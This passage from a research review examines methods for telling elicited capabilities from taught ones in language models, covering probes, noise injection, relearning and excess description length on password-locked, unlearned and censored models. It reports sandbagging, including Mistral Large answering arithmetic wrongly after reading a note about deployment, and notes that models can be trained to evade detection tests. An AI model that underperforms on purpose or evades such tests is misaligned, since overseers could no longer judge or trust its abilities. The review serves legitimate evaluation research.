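2. Record the model's activations at the end of each answer option, and find the average difference between the right options and the wrong ones. This difference is a direction in the space of activations.
3. On a new question, measure how far each option's activations lie along that direction.
4. Take the option with the highest value as the one the model recognises.

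Across eight models told to give wrong answers, the test picked the correct option on 70 to 87 per cent of questions the models knew and 28 to 40 per cent of questions they didn't know. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Ten known questions were enough for the test to work well on Gemma 2 9B.

The test also found the right option 93 per cent of the time in a password-locked model and 90 per cent in a circuit-broken one, both made by others. After unlearning with RMU, however, its accuracy on the forgotten subject fell from 85 to 39 per cent, close to the 35 per cent for questions the model had never known. A version of Qwen2.5 unlearned with NPO gave a similar result, but in another model the test's accuracy after NPO was 51 per cent. Dingeto classifies password-locking and circuit-breaking as concealment, and unlearning as erasure.

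The dispute is partly about definitions. Dingeto counts an ability as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring it back without any change to the weights, and as erased if none can. Deeb and Roger count a fact as erased only if the weights hold no information about it, so a model can meet Dingeto's definition of erasure and fail theirs. By their standard, their retraining test shows that most knowledge from pretraining survives unlearning. Dingeto doesn't dispute that fine-tuning can restore some of it.

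Dingeto's definition is suited to guarding against users who can only write prompts. But a weak supervisor can also train the student, so knowledge that returns after a little fine-tuning should not count as erased.

But the disagreement is partly factual. Some unlearned models recovered much of their knowledge when researchers emphasised the important words in a prompt, so they would count as cases of concealment under Dingeto's distinction.

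RMU pushes the activations for all text on the forgotten subject towards the same point, so a test that compares the activations of different answer options should fail whether or not the weights still hold the facts. Dingeto's test detects stored knowledge only if that knowledge reaches the activations. Dingeto accepts that a negative result does not show whether a fact was erased or never learned.

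Dingeto also offers a test for whether a model is hiding knowledge. The test compares the option the model recognises with the one it gives, and a large difference suggests concealment. It works only if the model has stored the knowledge and gives a conflicting answer. It also requires a copy of the model from before the change, because Dingeto fits the direction on that copy. A model trained to evade the test can defeat it.

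### Probes trained on easy questions

A weak supervisor would like to train a probe on questions that people can check and then use it on ones they can't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, December 2023) tests this on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contains "Bob". In an addition task, for example, a model given the name "Bob" accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. The set-up resembles password-locking, except that the model learns a specific kind of error instead of imitating a weaker model.

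They trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the correct answer, so a probe might learn to track either one. On Bob's prompts the two differ, much as the answers of Christiano and colleagues' two reporters differ when someone tampers with the camera.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly kept tracking the correct answer, but in later layers they sometimes switched to tracking Bob's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer where a probe performs nearly as well on Alice's prompts as it does at its best layer. A supervisor can apply this rule without knowing any answers to Bob's questions.

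They measured success with a version of PGR. The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe closed 89 per cent of the gap between them on Bob's prompts. When they trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best still closed 75 per cent.

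This result is encouraging for supervisors who can label only easy cases, and the signal comes from stored knowledge. But these models were trained to answer hard questions correctly whenever Alice's name appeared. That training may have made the correct answer easier for a probe to find, and training on the strong half of the data may do the same in a password-locked model. Probing a base model without that training would be a harder test.

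The researchers also built an alarm that detects unusual patterns in the probes' readings across layers. They set it up using only Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, averaged over the tasks, but worked less well on tasks where the two characters' answers hardly differed. Because the alarm responds to the switch between two ways of answering, it mostly detects the deliberately trained behavior.

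Later work on larger models gave mixed results. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues tried probes designed to detect signs of deception instead of the right answer. The probes gave higher readings on many of the tests where the locked 70-billion-parameter model Cedar was underperforming. But they also raised false alarms on harmless models trained to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. On the other locked model, Oak, the readings were no higher when it was hiding its ability than when it had the password. A model can apparently learn to underperform without producing the activations these probes detect.

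### Breaking the suppression with noise

Another approach is to damage a model slightly and see whether it improves. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add random numbers to a model's weights. They repeat this with more and more noise, and with five different sets of random numbers. They then calculate:

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

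Noise should only lower the performance of a model that is already performing at its full ability. In a model that is underperforming, noise may disrupt the cause of the underperformance before it does much harm to the ability itself.

Ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models that were trying to answer correctly and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models told to underperform. Two password-locked models reached 5.0 on school mathematics and 3.1 on questions about hazardous subjects, but stayed at about 1 when the prompt included the password.

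The researchers also tested a case in which nobody told the model to do badly. Mistral Large read a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well in arithmetic, and then solved only 67 per cent of 30 problems. Its written reasoning sometimes cited the note as a reason to answer incorrectly. With the right noise, it solved all 30.

Some of the largest ratios may exaggerate how much ability came back. A model told to get multiple-choice questions wrong can score well below chance, so noise that merely scrambles its answers would raise the score toward chance. This can't explain the mathematics results, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

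The method worked much less well on Taylor and colleagues' locked models in 2025. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were hiding an ability and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but too small and inconsistent to identify individual cases of hiding. Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise does not distinguish deliberate hiding from an ordinary failure to draw out a model's best performance.

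The improvement from adding noise depends on how easily the noise breaks the suppression compared with the ability, so the test mainly detects suppression. The score can rise only if the ability is there, but noise can't supply a missing link, such as the one between a name and an employer in Allen-Zhu and Li's models. An unchanged score is therefore very weak evidence about naturally latent knowledge.

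### Testing models that nobody altered

A few results come from models that were never trained to hide what they knew. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German and then only on French, as happens to a child adopted into another country. When the researchers trained these models on German again, they reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had never been exposed to it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers.

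This is good evidence that relearning can detect stored knowledge that nobody deliberately suppressed. But the saving is tiny compared with the manyfold difference in the chess models, so a relearning test designed around differences that large could easily miss a saving this small.

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tested ten ordinary models on questions about Harry Potter, which the models know, and about invented authors, whom they can't know. For each question, they measured how the activations changed when they replaced the name with an anonymous one. They expected the changes to point in similar directions across questions if a model knew the subject, and to scatter if it didn't. Their main measures separated the two sets of questions in all ten models.

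Since nobody had suppressed anything, the signal can't come from suppression, but it may not come only from knowledge. The Harry Potter questions all belong to one fictional world, while the others are about several unrelated people, which could also make the directions scatter. Invented authors are also an imperfect example of missing knowledge, because Yang and Yeung found that a model retrained without facts from the same collection could still predict them fairly well from the style of the remaining ones. Neither group contains facts that a model holds but fails to express, so the result doesn't show where those would fall.

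Dingeto's questions that models "don't know" come closer to that case. The group includes any question the model gets wrong in at least one ordering of the options, so it may contain some naturally latent answers. The test picked the right option only slightly more often than chance, and some of that excess could come from questions the models could answer in most orderings. Either the models held few latent answers to these questions, or they held them in a form that a direction fitted on answers the models knew well can't detect.

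## Can the amount learned in fine-tuning separate elicitation from teaching?

Relearning tests usually count the examples or tokens a model needs, but some examples carry far more information than others. Excess description length (EDL) instead measures how much information the model gets from its training data. A model should need very little information to start showing an ability it already has, and much more to learn one it lacks.

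### Measuring what a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues explain EDL by imagining two people with identical copies of a model. Both have the questions in a training set, but only one has the answers and must send them to the other. The sender encodes each answer using the model's own predictions, so answers the model considers more likely take shorter messages. Both people then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way and move on to the next. The total length of the messages is the sum of the model's losses on each answer just before it trains on that answer.

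Part of that total is information the model never absorbs, because even the finished model can't predict new answers perfectly. EDL subtracts this part:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example before any training, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second example after training on the first, and so on. n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on test examples. Training may continue for several more passes, but only losses from the first pass enter the sum. EDL adds up how far each first-pass loss exceeds L.

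Suppose a model is fine-tuned on 1,000 examples and its loss falls from 2.0 nats to 0.2. The loss on the first example is 1.8 nats above the final loss. If the next two losses are 0.3 and 0.1 nats above it, and the rest equal it, EDL is the sum of these excesses, 2.2 nats, or about 3 bits. If the excess instead falls evenly to zero over the whole set, it averages 0.9 nats per example, and EDL is about 900 nats, or 1,300 bits. Testing the model before and after training would show the same improvement in both cases.

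The result also depends on the training procedure. Developers usually train on batches, and EDL counts each example at the model's loss before it trained on that batch. If the fast learner needed three batches of 32 examples rather than three single examples, its EDL would be about 70 nats instead of 2.2. The slow learner's EDL would rise only from 900 to about 930. The learning rate also affects EDL, so Donoway and colleagues advise using the same procedure for every model in a comparison. EDL can be negative if a model trains for so long that it gets worse on test examples.

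### What a small total can mean

A small EDL doesn't always indicate elicitation. Donoway and colleagues consider a training set with random labels. If a coin flip decides each label, the best possible loss on new examples is 0.69 nats both before and after training. The model may memorise every training label, but this doesn't help it predict the labels of new examples, so EDL is about zero.

A small EDL is therefore evidence of elicitation only if the test loss also falls. This matters for facts like those in Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, which the model had memorised but fine-tuning mostly could not elicit. Fine-tuning would presumably teach such a model little more than the format and the most common answers. The EDL would then be small, as it would be for a model that had never seen the biographies.

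Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL changes with the size of the training set. In one of their simplified models, a task consists of K separate concepts, and learning each one lowers the loss on its questions by Δ. A single example is enough to learn a concept. The expected EDL after n examples is approximately:

EDL = K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

For 100 concepts worth 2 nats each, this gives:

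| Training examples | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 nats | 0.09 nats |
| 179 | 107 nats | 0.60 nats |
| 1,000 | 200 nats | 0.20 nats |

After ten examples, the model still fails on most test questions, so what it has learned seldom helps. Further examples help more until the model has seen most of the concepts, and after that they mostly repeat what it knows. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect EDL per example to rise and then fall when training teaches a new ability. When training elicits an existing ability, they expect EDL per example to fall from the start, because the first few examples supply nearly everything the model needs.

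Learning the answer format can blur this difference. A model may have to learn to begin with "The answer is", which takes few examples even if the model can't do the task. EDL per example can then fall at first, as it would in elicitation, and rise only when the model begins to learn the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer or teaching the format beforehand.

Their framework also helps explain how one example can bring out a whole ability. Suppose a model finds eight rules equally plausible, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain question. The label "yes" then has a probability of one in eight, so it carries 3 bits and leaves only that rule. A yes-or-no label can carry this much only when it is unlikely, and on average it carries at most 1 bit.

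A weak supervisor could compute EDL without any correct answers, but couldn't tell from it whether the student had learned the task or learned to imitate the supervisor. EDL measures how well a model learns to predict the labels, whether or not they are correct. Random mistakes raise the training and test losses by about the same amount, so they largely cancel out. But if a supervisor makes predictable mistakes, learning them lowers the loss on the supervisor's other labels, and EDL counts this as useful information.

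### Tests on real models

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applied EDL to several families of language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of the best performance a model could reach.

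To show that prior knowledge causes this difference, researchers have to control what a model knows. *Bits That Count* reports experiments that do this, and Donoway and colleagues give some numbers from a companion study of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Teaching a model multiplication beforehand, in operator notation such as 6 × 7, cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of about 10 to 100. Such training also changed the pattern expected from teaching into the one expected from elicitation. Shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero.

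The model in the multiplication experiment is a closer match for naturally latent knowledge than a suppressed model is, because nobody trained it to hide the skill. The later task presumably presented multiplication in a different form, since otherwise the model would have had little left to learn. But the model had recently received deliberate training in multiplication, whereas a naturally latent fact may have appeared only a few times in pretraining.

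The number of parameters that training has to change may also help tell elicitation from teaching. Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, called an adapter. According to Donoway and colleagues, small adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation, but at more than 1 bit in teaching. For an adapter with 100,000 parameters, that means 1,000 to 10,000 bits in elicitation and more than 100,000 in teaching. The researchers don't yet have a theory that explains these values.

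Elicitation can work with far fewer parameters than that. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained randomly chosen parameters and left the others fixed. Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. The share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across tasks, model sizes and model families. This share differs from the PGR in weak-to-strong experiments, which starts from the weak supervisor's score.

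At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, which is enough to record the answers to 800 four-option questions but hardly enough to teach a broad subject from scratch. It could easily be enough to teach a format, though. If a pretrained model scores badly partly because it answers in the wrong format, correcting this could account for some of the gain.

The paper describes the parameter count only as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching. Never-taught models would be a useful comparison because they can also learn through small changes. Marosi and Antal found that their never-taught chess models could learn king safety when only a small adapter or a single upper layer was trainable, though this took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training every parameter. Even the adapters have far more than 100 parameters, so the result doesn't contradict the 2025 finding.

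### Making answers likelier or bringing new ones within reach

A different approach is to consider what a model could already produce before training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls this the model's accessible support, meaning every answer or behaviour the model can produce with a limited budget of sampling, search and training. In the paper's terms, training elicits a capability if it makes answers within this range more likely, and creates one if it extends the range.

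They borrow the idea of free energy from physics. Training gives each possible answer an energy, which is low if the training favours the answer, and the model tries to minimise:

free energy = average energy + β × KL

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best solution multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends on the energy:

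new probability = original probability × exp(−energy/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In reinforcement learning, the energy is the reward with its sign reversed. Suppose a model originally gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.001, and the right answer earns 1 unit more reward. The right answer becomes about 25 times as probable as the wrong one if β is 0.1, but only about a sixth as probable if β is 0.2. A small change in the training settings can produce a sudden jump in accuracy, even though the model could already give the right answer.

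Li and Liu describe four situations, depending on how hard the answer is to reach:

- The model already gives the answer fairly reliably, and training makes it more consistent.
- The answer is rare but appears when the model makes many attempts, so training can select and reinforce it.
- The answer lies behind a barrier of unlikely steps. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time, only one attempt in 10 billion succeeds. A search that checks each step before continuing would need about 100 tries.
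- The model has no practical way to produce the answer without new information or a different kind of training.

They count the first two as elicitation, and say that creation requires something that changes what the model can reach, such as search, tools or new data. One objection is that reinforcement learning sometimes finds solutions that nobody demonstrated. Li and Liu agree that it can help create capabilities, but attribute this to the whole process, including the search that finds the solutions and the checks that select them. Supervised fine-tuning can also go beyond elicitation if its demonstrations come from such a search.

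Their paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and the line it draws between elicitation and teaching depends on how many attempts the budget allows. An answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts counts as reachable with a budget of 100,000 attempts but not with 100. Still, the account fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that training with rewards could recover a locked ability if the model sometimes succeeded, but not if it produced random tokens.

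The account is less helpful for deciding whether a model still holds an ability. A model trained to output random tokens unless given a password has almost no chance of producing a correct solution without it. Recovering the ability might therefore count as creation, even though the password would restore it at once. Unlearned facts raise the same difficulty. In Kaleem's suppressed versions of Qwen3, the right city had an average log-probability of about −70 nats, or less than one chance in a trillion trillion. No realistic amount of sampling would produce it, yet the frozen layers still held the fact. Li and Liu's definition allows for some training, so whether this case counts as elicitation depends on how much it allows.

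### How suppression distorts the measurement

EDL has a related problem with over-suppressed answers. The following calculation is an inference from its definition and Kaleem's log-probabilities, not a published measurement.

In Kaleem's never-taught Qwen3 model, the right city had an average log-probability of −11.4 nats, compared with about −70 in the suppressed models. If researchers fine-tuned each model on four of the forgotten facts in one batch, the four answers would have a total negative log-probability of about 46 nats in the never-taught model and 280 in a suppressed one. Picking one of 12 equally likely cities takes only 2.5 nats, or 10 for all four facts. Most of the 280 nats would therefore come from how improbable unlearning had made the answers, and very little from the facts themselves.

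An invented example shows how this could reverse the result. Take the two models from the earlier example, which start with a loss of 2.0 and end at 0.2. One has the skill and learns to show it after three examples, while the other lacks it and improves evenly over all 1,000. Now suppose that unlearning adds 38 nats to the starting loss of each, and that every example, or every batch, halves what remains of this addition. The totals are then roughly:

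| Model | EDL, one example at a time | EDL, batches of 32 | First EDL figure divided by the fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the skill | 2.2 nats | 70 nats | 1.2 |
| Lacks the skill | 900 nats | 930 nats | 500 |
| Has the skill, over-suppressed | 78 nats | 2,500 nats | 2 |
| Lacks the skill, over-suppressed | 976 nats | 3,360 nats | 25 |

With batches of 32, the over-suppressed model that has the skill absorbs more than twice as much information as the ordinary model that lacks it. A researcher who judged by the total would wrongly conclude that training had taught the skill. EDL would still correctly measure the information needed to change the model's predictions, but most of that information would be needed to undo the suppression.

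How EDL changes with training set size might better separate elicitation from teaching. If the suppression lifts quickly, EDL per example should fall as the set grows, which Donoway and colleagues expect from elicitation. But in a model that lacks the skill, the large early losses could obscure a later period of real learning.

Dividing EDL by the fall in loss partly helps. It brings the over-suppressed model that has the skill down to 2, close to the 1.2 for its ordinary counterpart. But it also brings the over-suppressed model that lacks the skill down from 500 to 25, because the large starting loss makes the slow learning look small. A fair comparison therefore needs a never-taught model put through the same suppression.

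Password-locked models should mostly avoid this problem. If a locked model imitates a weak model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, its starting loss is only 1.6 nats. But long answers can produce a high EDL. A 200-token demonstration contributes 200 nats if each token's loss exceeds the final loss by 1 nat, so recovering a capability from a single demonstration can take more than a few bits.

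Researchers could check the inference directly with Kaleem's models. They would fine-tune the never-taught and suppressed models on half of the forgotten people, one fact at a time, recording the loss on each answer before training on it. They would then measure the final loss on the other half. The never-taught model can learn only which cities are possible answers, so its final loss should not fall much below 2.5 nats. If the inference is right, the suppressed model should reach a lower final loss but have a higher EDL, with most of the difference coming from the first few examples.

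Fine-tuning on the control people would provide a further check. None of the models learned their cities, but suppression lowered the log-probability of those cities by another 13 to 21 nats in Qwen3. If the early losses were unusually large for these people too, the extra loss could not come from recovering stored facts.

This experiment would not show what happens when training can teach the missing ability, because learning some people's cities doesn't reveal anyone else's. Marosi and Antal's chess models would be better for testing that. Researchers could use gradient ascent to suppress king safety in both a fully trained model and one that was never taught it, then measure EDL as each learns to answer checks. They could also measure EDL on the permuted rule, which is equally hard to learn from random weights, to see how EDL differs when the model has much less relevant knowledge.

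They could then repeat the measurement after a short warm-up on chess data without the king-safety targets. Such a warm-up undid gradient ascent in Marosi and Antal's experiments. If it removes the large early losses but the never-taught model still improves slowly, the suppression caused those losses. The warm-up might not work after RMU, because similar training failed to undo RMU in the molecule models.

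## What does a test validated on suppressed models show about natural latent knowledge?

A researcher who suppresses a skill in a model knows that a good test should find it. Nobody can be sure of this with natural latent knowledge, so researchers have to infer how well a test would work there from its results on suppressed models. How reliable this inference is depends partly on whether they want to elicit an ability or only detect it.

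### Methods that elicit and tests that detect

Trials on locked models hardly matter when an elicitation method works on an ordinary model and someone can check the answers. A base model that solves twice as many new problems after training on four demonstrations has improved, whether or not the method ever worked on a locked model. The trials matter more when the method fails and a developer would like to conclude that the model lacks the ability because the method would have elicited it from a locked model.

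A detection test, such as a probe or a relearning test, gives only a verdict. To interpret it, researchers need to know how often the test finds knowledge that is there (s) and how often it reports knowledge that is missing (f). Suppressed models provide an estimate of s, and never-taught models provide one of f. If p is the chance, before the test, that the model has the knowledge, then after a negative result that chance is:

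p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a test detects 95 per cent of suppressed skills and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of skills the model was never taught. If a skill has an even chance of being present, a negative result lowers that chance to 5 per cent. But if the test detects only 30 per cent of naturally latent skills, a negative result lowers the chance only to 42 per cent, which gives the developer very little evidence that the skill is absent.

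A lower detection rate weakens positive results less than negative ones. The chance that a model has the latent knowledge after a positive result is ps / [ps + (1 − p)f], which is 95 per cent with the first detection rate and 86 per cent with the second. This assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same in natural cases.

Weak supervision removes some of the advantage that elicitation methods have. In a forum post about their paper on password-locked models, Roger and Greenblatt define elicitation as getting good average performance when one can tell how good the model's output is. A weak supervisor often can't tell, so it may not notice that a method has worked, or may mistake a convincing wrong answer for a success.

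Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides the case for elicitation by training into two claims, that the training signal penalizes the model for performing below its ability and that training then removes the poor performance. Experiments that unlock a model with correct demonstrations test only the second claim. The first claim fails if human graders cannot distinguish a model's best work from worse work, and training may then teach the model to exploit the graders' mistakes.

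Greenblatt and colleagues came closer to testing both claims when they trained locked models on Llama 7B's answers. The locked models often stayed far below the scores they reached with the password. Even for suppressed skills, then, training that worked with good demonstrations often failed with mediocre ones.

### Why researchers start with suppressed models

Krasheninnikov (2024) says in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk on the password-locking experiments, that the main reason to use password-locked models is that the capability is definitely there, so researchers know what to aim for and whether they have reached it.

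Knowing what a model has learned also helps expose faulty measurements. In an early version of Kaleem's code, GPT-2 received the wrong position for each word when it processed prompts of different lengths together. The model that had learned all the facts scored only 38 per cent on the ones it was later meant to forget, and 100 per cent after Kaleem fixed the code. In a natural case, where researchers don't know what the model has learned, 38 per cent might have looked plausible.

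Natural failures were also hard to find when Greenblatt and colleagues wrote their paper in May 2024. One of their examples came from Perez and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Researchers have since documented many more. For example, Calderon and colleagues found facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete in context but not recall. However, these cases have nothing like a password score to show how much a perfect method could recover.

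Even a very artificial test case can set a useful minimum requirement. *Password-locked models*, the 2023 proposal that led to the paper, argues that if an evaluation underestimates locked models, a sufficiently capable deceptive model could fool it too. It adds that the converse is probably false, so an evaluation that passes this test might still miss a deceptive model. If suppressed skills are easier to find than naturally latent ones, then by the same reasoning a method that can't recover a suppressed skill should not be trusted to recover a naturally latent one.

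Redwood Research argues that a few successes on varied suppressed models can do much to validate a method if there is also a good theory of why it works. It accepts that these models are all alike in having been designed to underperform, and that natural underperformance may work differently.

Its theory is that training easily removes simple habits. If a model performs well in one situation and badly in a very similar one, little information distinguishes the two, and a few examples may be enough to extend the good performance to both. The cause of the bad performance would then not matter much.

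This theory also suggests when results from locked models may not apply. For the users who called themselves uneducated, the same change to the prompt should restore the better answers to every question, so we would expect a few demonstrations to work as they do on a locked model. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could supply a person's employer only after the text of that person's biography, so each person needed a different prompt. There was no single habit for training to remove, and training on some people barely helped with the others. A developer could therefore check whether one general change to the prompt improves answers across a whole task. If it does, results from locked models are more likely to apply.

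### Greenblatt and colleagues' own doubts

Greenblatt and colleagues list three ways in which password-locked models may differ from natural cases.

First, natural latent knowledge may have a different and more complicated internal cause than a password-dependent rule. In the discussion under *Password-locked models*, a reader asked whether researchers could connect a good model and a bad one with a hard-coded switch. The reply was that a single trained network is probably better for studying the effects of training, because these are likely to depend on how the model is built. By the same reasoning, the results may depend on whether there is a switch, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models had a missing link instead of one.

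They also worry that a real model might never produce an answer good enough to reward. Their weak models had trained on the strong models' answers, so a locked model that imitated a weak model still made a real attempt at the task and sometimes succeeded. A naturally latent skill might not show up in a model's attempts at all. The smaller models that Rahman and colleagues tried on graph puzzles never solved one, so reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reward. But those models may have lacked the skill altogether, and a developer would want to know whether they did.

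The third difference is salience. A locked model learns to imitate a strong model when the password is present, and Greenblatt and colleagues had usually trained that strong model separately to do the task well. Even without the password, good answers may therefore remain more likely in a locked model than in a model whose knowledge is naturally latent. For this reason, Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about innocent failures than about deliberate underperformance.

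This worry applies directly to weak-to-strong generalization, in which the supervisor's labels have to pick out the right concept. Roger and Greenblatt found a little evidence against it when they briefly tried pretraining a model to make various kinds of bad code more salient before they locked it. The effects were very small. But making bad answers more salient is different from making good answers less salient, and the locked model had still practised giving good answers.

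Roger and Greenblatt think locked models might be "too conservative" as a stand-in for innocent failures, because in ordinary models, good demonstrations in a few areas usually improve performance in many others. They think locked models might also not be conservative enough, because good answers are likely to be much less salient in a model that nobody locked.

A high recovery rate can reflect a loose lock as well as a good method, and a naturally latent skill has no lock. On multiple-choice questions, Greenblatt and colleagues first locked a model by training it to copy another model's probabilities for each option. Its scores rose noticeably when they trained it further on weak answers, so they switched to correct labels, which locked the model more firmly. A method tested only on the first model would have looked better than it was.

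### Suppressed cases are not always easier

The minimum-requirement argument assumes that suppressed skills are easier to find than natural latent knowledge. There is good evidence that deliberately trained behaviours can be unusually easy to detect with tests that look inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. It compared each model's activations on unrelated text with those of the original model, and the difference often revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. These traces were far stronger than those left by ordinary chat training. A test that picks up such traces would do very well on suppressed models but find nothing in an unaltered model.

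*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained each behaviour into models in different ways, then tried to detect it with several methods. For most behaviours, detection success depended heavily on how the model had been trained and was substantially lower than earlier studies suggested. No training method made the behaviour easy to find across all models and detection methods. This suggests that a detection rate measured on one kind of suppressed model may not apply to another kind, let alone to a model that nobody suppressed.

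In one example involving prompting, the planted case was harder. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The team wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of them for the main tests. The model sometimes answered truthfully, so it had at least some of the knowledge.

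One of the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers was to include in the prompt 16 examples of the model accurately answering unrelated questions about common misconceptions. Greenblatt and colleagues had put correct examples in the prompt of their locked mathematics model, and it made no difference. A developer who chose methods by their performance on that model would have rejected one that works on censored models in actual use. The tasks are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows why failing on a suppressed model does not always disqualify a method.

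The censored models are a more realistic test than locked ones, but their knowledge isn't naturally latent in the sense used here, because developers trained them to withhold it. It is also unclear how much a method could recover from them at best. Casademunt and colleagues took their list of more than 1,500 true facts from another model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the Qwen models may never have learned some of them. If a method recovers 60 per cent of the list, we can't tell how much of the rest is still hidden.

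A suppressed skill can also be unusually hard to recover with reinforcement learning. In *Password-locked models*, small Pythia models learned to add as many as ten one-digit numbers, writing out each step. They also learned to leave out every number after the sixth when the password was absent. The models were then trained on correct answers to short sums and rewarded for correct answers to sums of any length. In all four models, accuracy on the long sums without the password barely rose.

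A model that was just careless with long sums would presumably get some right, and rewards could then reinforce those answers. The locked models, however, had learned to make the same mistake every time. The proposal's author thinks that longer training or more skill with reinforcement learning might have solved this task, but expects that similar tasks would require an enormous amount of random exploration.

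Unlearning can make knowledge harder to elicit by making the right answer far too unlikely for sampling to find, as it did in Kaleem's suppressed models. A sampling method that fails on these models might work well on a naturally latent fact if the right answer is almost as likely as the model's top answer.

If a method fails on a suppressed model, the failure counts against using it on natural latent knowledge only if the obstacle that caused it also occurs in natural cases. A method may also succeed by relying on something that suppression added, such as a single habit to undo or a strong trace of the fine-tuning, and that success doesn't count in its favour.

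### A cut-off in the wrong place

Even a test that measures the right thing can give wrong results if researchers choose its cut-off using the wrong models. Suppose they use how much training a model needs to relearn a skill to decide whether training elicited the skill or taught it. The figures below are invented but similar in scale to those that Marosi and Antal found in chess. The last row is for a control rule like their permuted one, which is as hard for an untrained model as the true rule but is unrelated to the subject.

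| What the model has to learn or recover | Data needed, as a share of learning from scratch | Verdict with a cut-off of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| A suppressed skill | 0.05% | Elicited |
| A skill the model was never taught | 0.5% | Taught |
| A meaningless rule of equal difficulty | 5% | Taught |

The researchers know that the suppressed skills are there, so they set the cut-off at 0.1 per cent to include all of them. This cut-off also separates them perfectly from the never-taught skills. But the test gives the same verdict for the never-taught skill and the meaningless rule, although the model needed only a tenth as much data to learn the skill. It needed less because of what it already knew about the subject.

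Suppose the researchers apply this cut-off to a strong student that has corrected 100 of its weak supervisor's mistakes. Of these corrections, 20 rely on skills that return like suppressed ones, and 80 rely on skills that return like never-taught ones. The student already had much of what it needed for those 80 too, and the labels supplied only the rest, but the researchers would report that weak supervision elicited 20 corrections and taught 80. A developer might then wrongly conclude that most of the gain depends on what supervisors can teach and will disappear once models know more than their supervisors.

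Weak labels make this error more likely. The researchers set their cut-off with correct labels, but a student in a weak-to-strong experiment learns from labels with mistakes in them. As a rough statistical rule, if a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, a learner needs more labels by a factor of:

1 / (1 − 2e)²

With 30 per cent of labels wrong, the factor is about 6. A suppressed skill that returned at 0.05 per cent with correct labels would need about 0.3 per cent, and the test would classify it as taught, even though only the quality of the supervision has changed. The rule probably exaggerates the effect for skills that return after almost any further training, and it doesn't cover predictable mistakes, which a student may learn to copy.

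The opposite error can arise as models improve. With a target of 0.60, Marosi and Antal's formula implies that a never-taught skill needs 0.5 per cent of the usual data when a fully trained model with the same background loss gives the right kind of answer a probability of about 0.90, but only 0.1 per cent when that probability is about 0.95. A slightly better model would therefore fall below the cut-off, and the test would classify the skill as elicited even though the model had never received a training signal for it.

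Marosi and Antal found that the cost at a given surplus roughly halved with each tenfold increase in model size, across models with 9.7 to 431 million parameters. If this trend held for larger models, a cut-off set on a model with 70 million parameters would be almost four times too high for one with 7 billion.

Some skills are also so simple that a good learner picks them up almost at once. In Othello, a player with no legal move has to pass. Models never trained to predict these passes learned the rule within about eight training steps. A model never trained to predict the digits that close rings in molecules gave the right digit a probability of 0.0004, which rose to 0.36 two steps after training on these digits began. If a weak supervisor taught a student an equally simple skill, a test based only on learning speed would wrongly count it as one the student already had.

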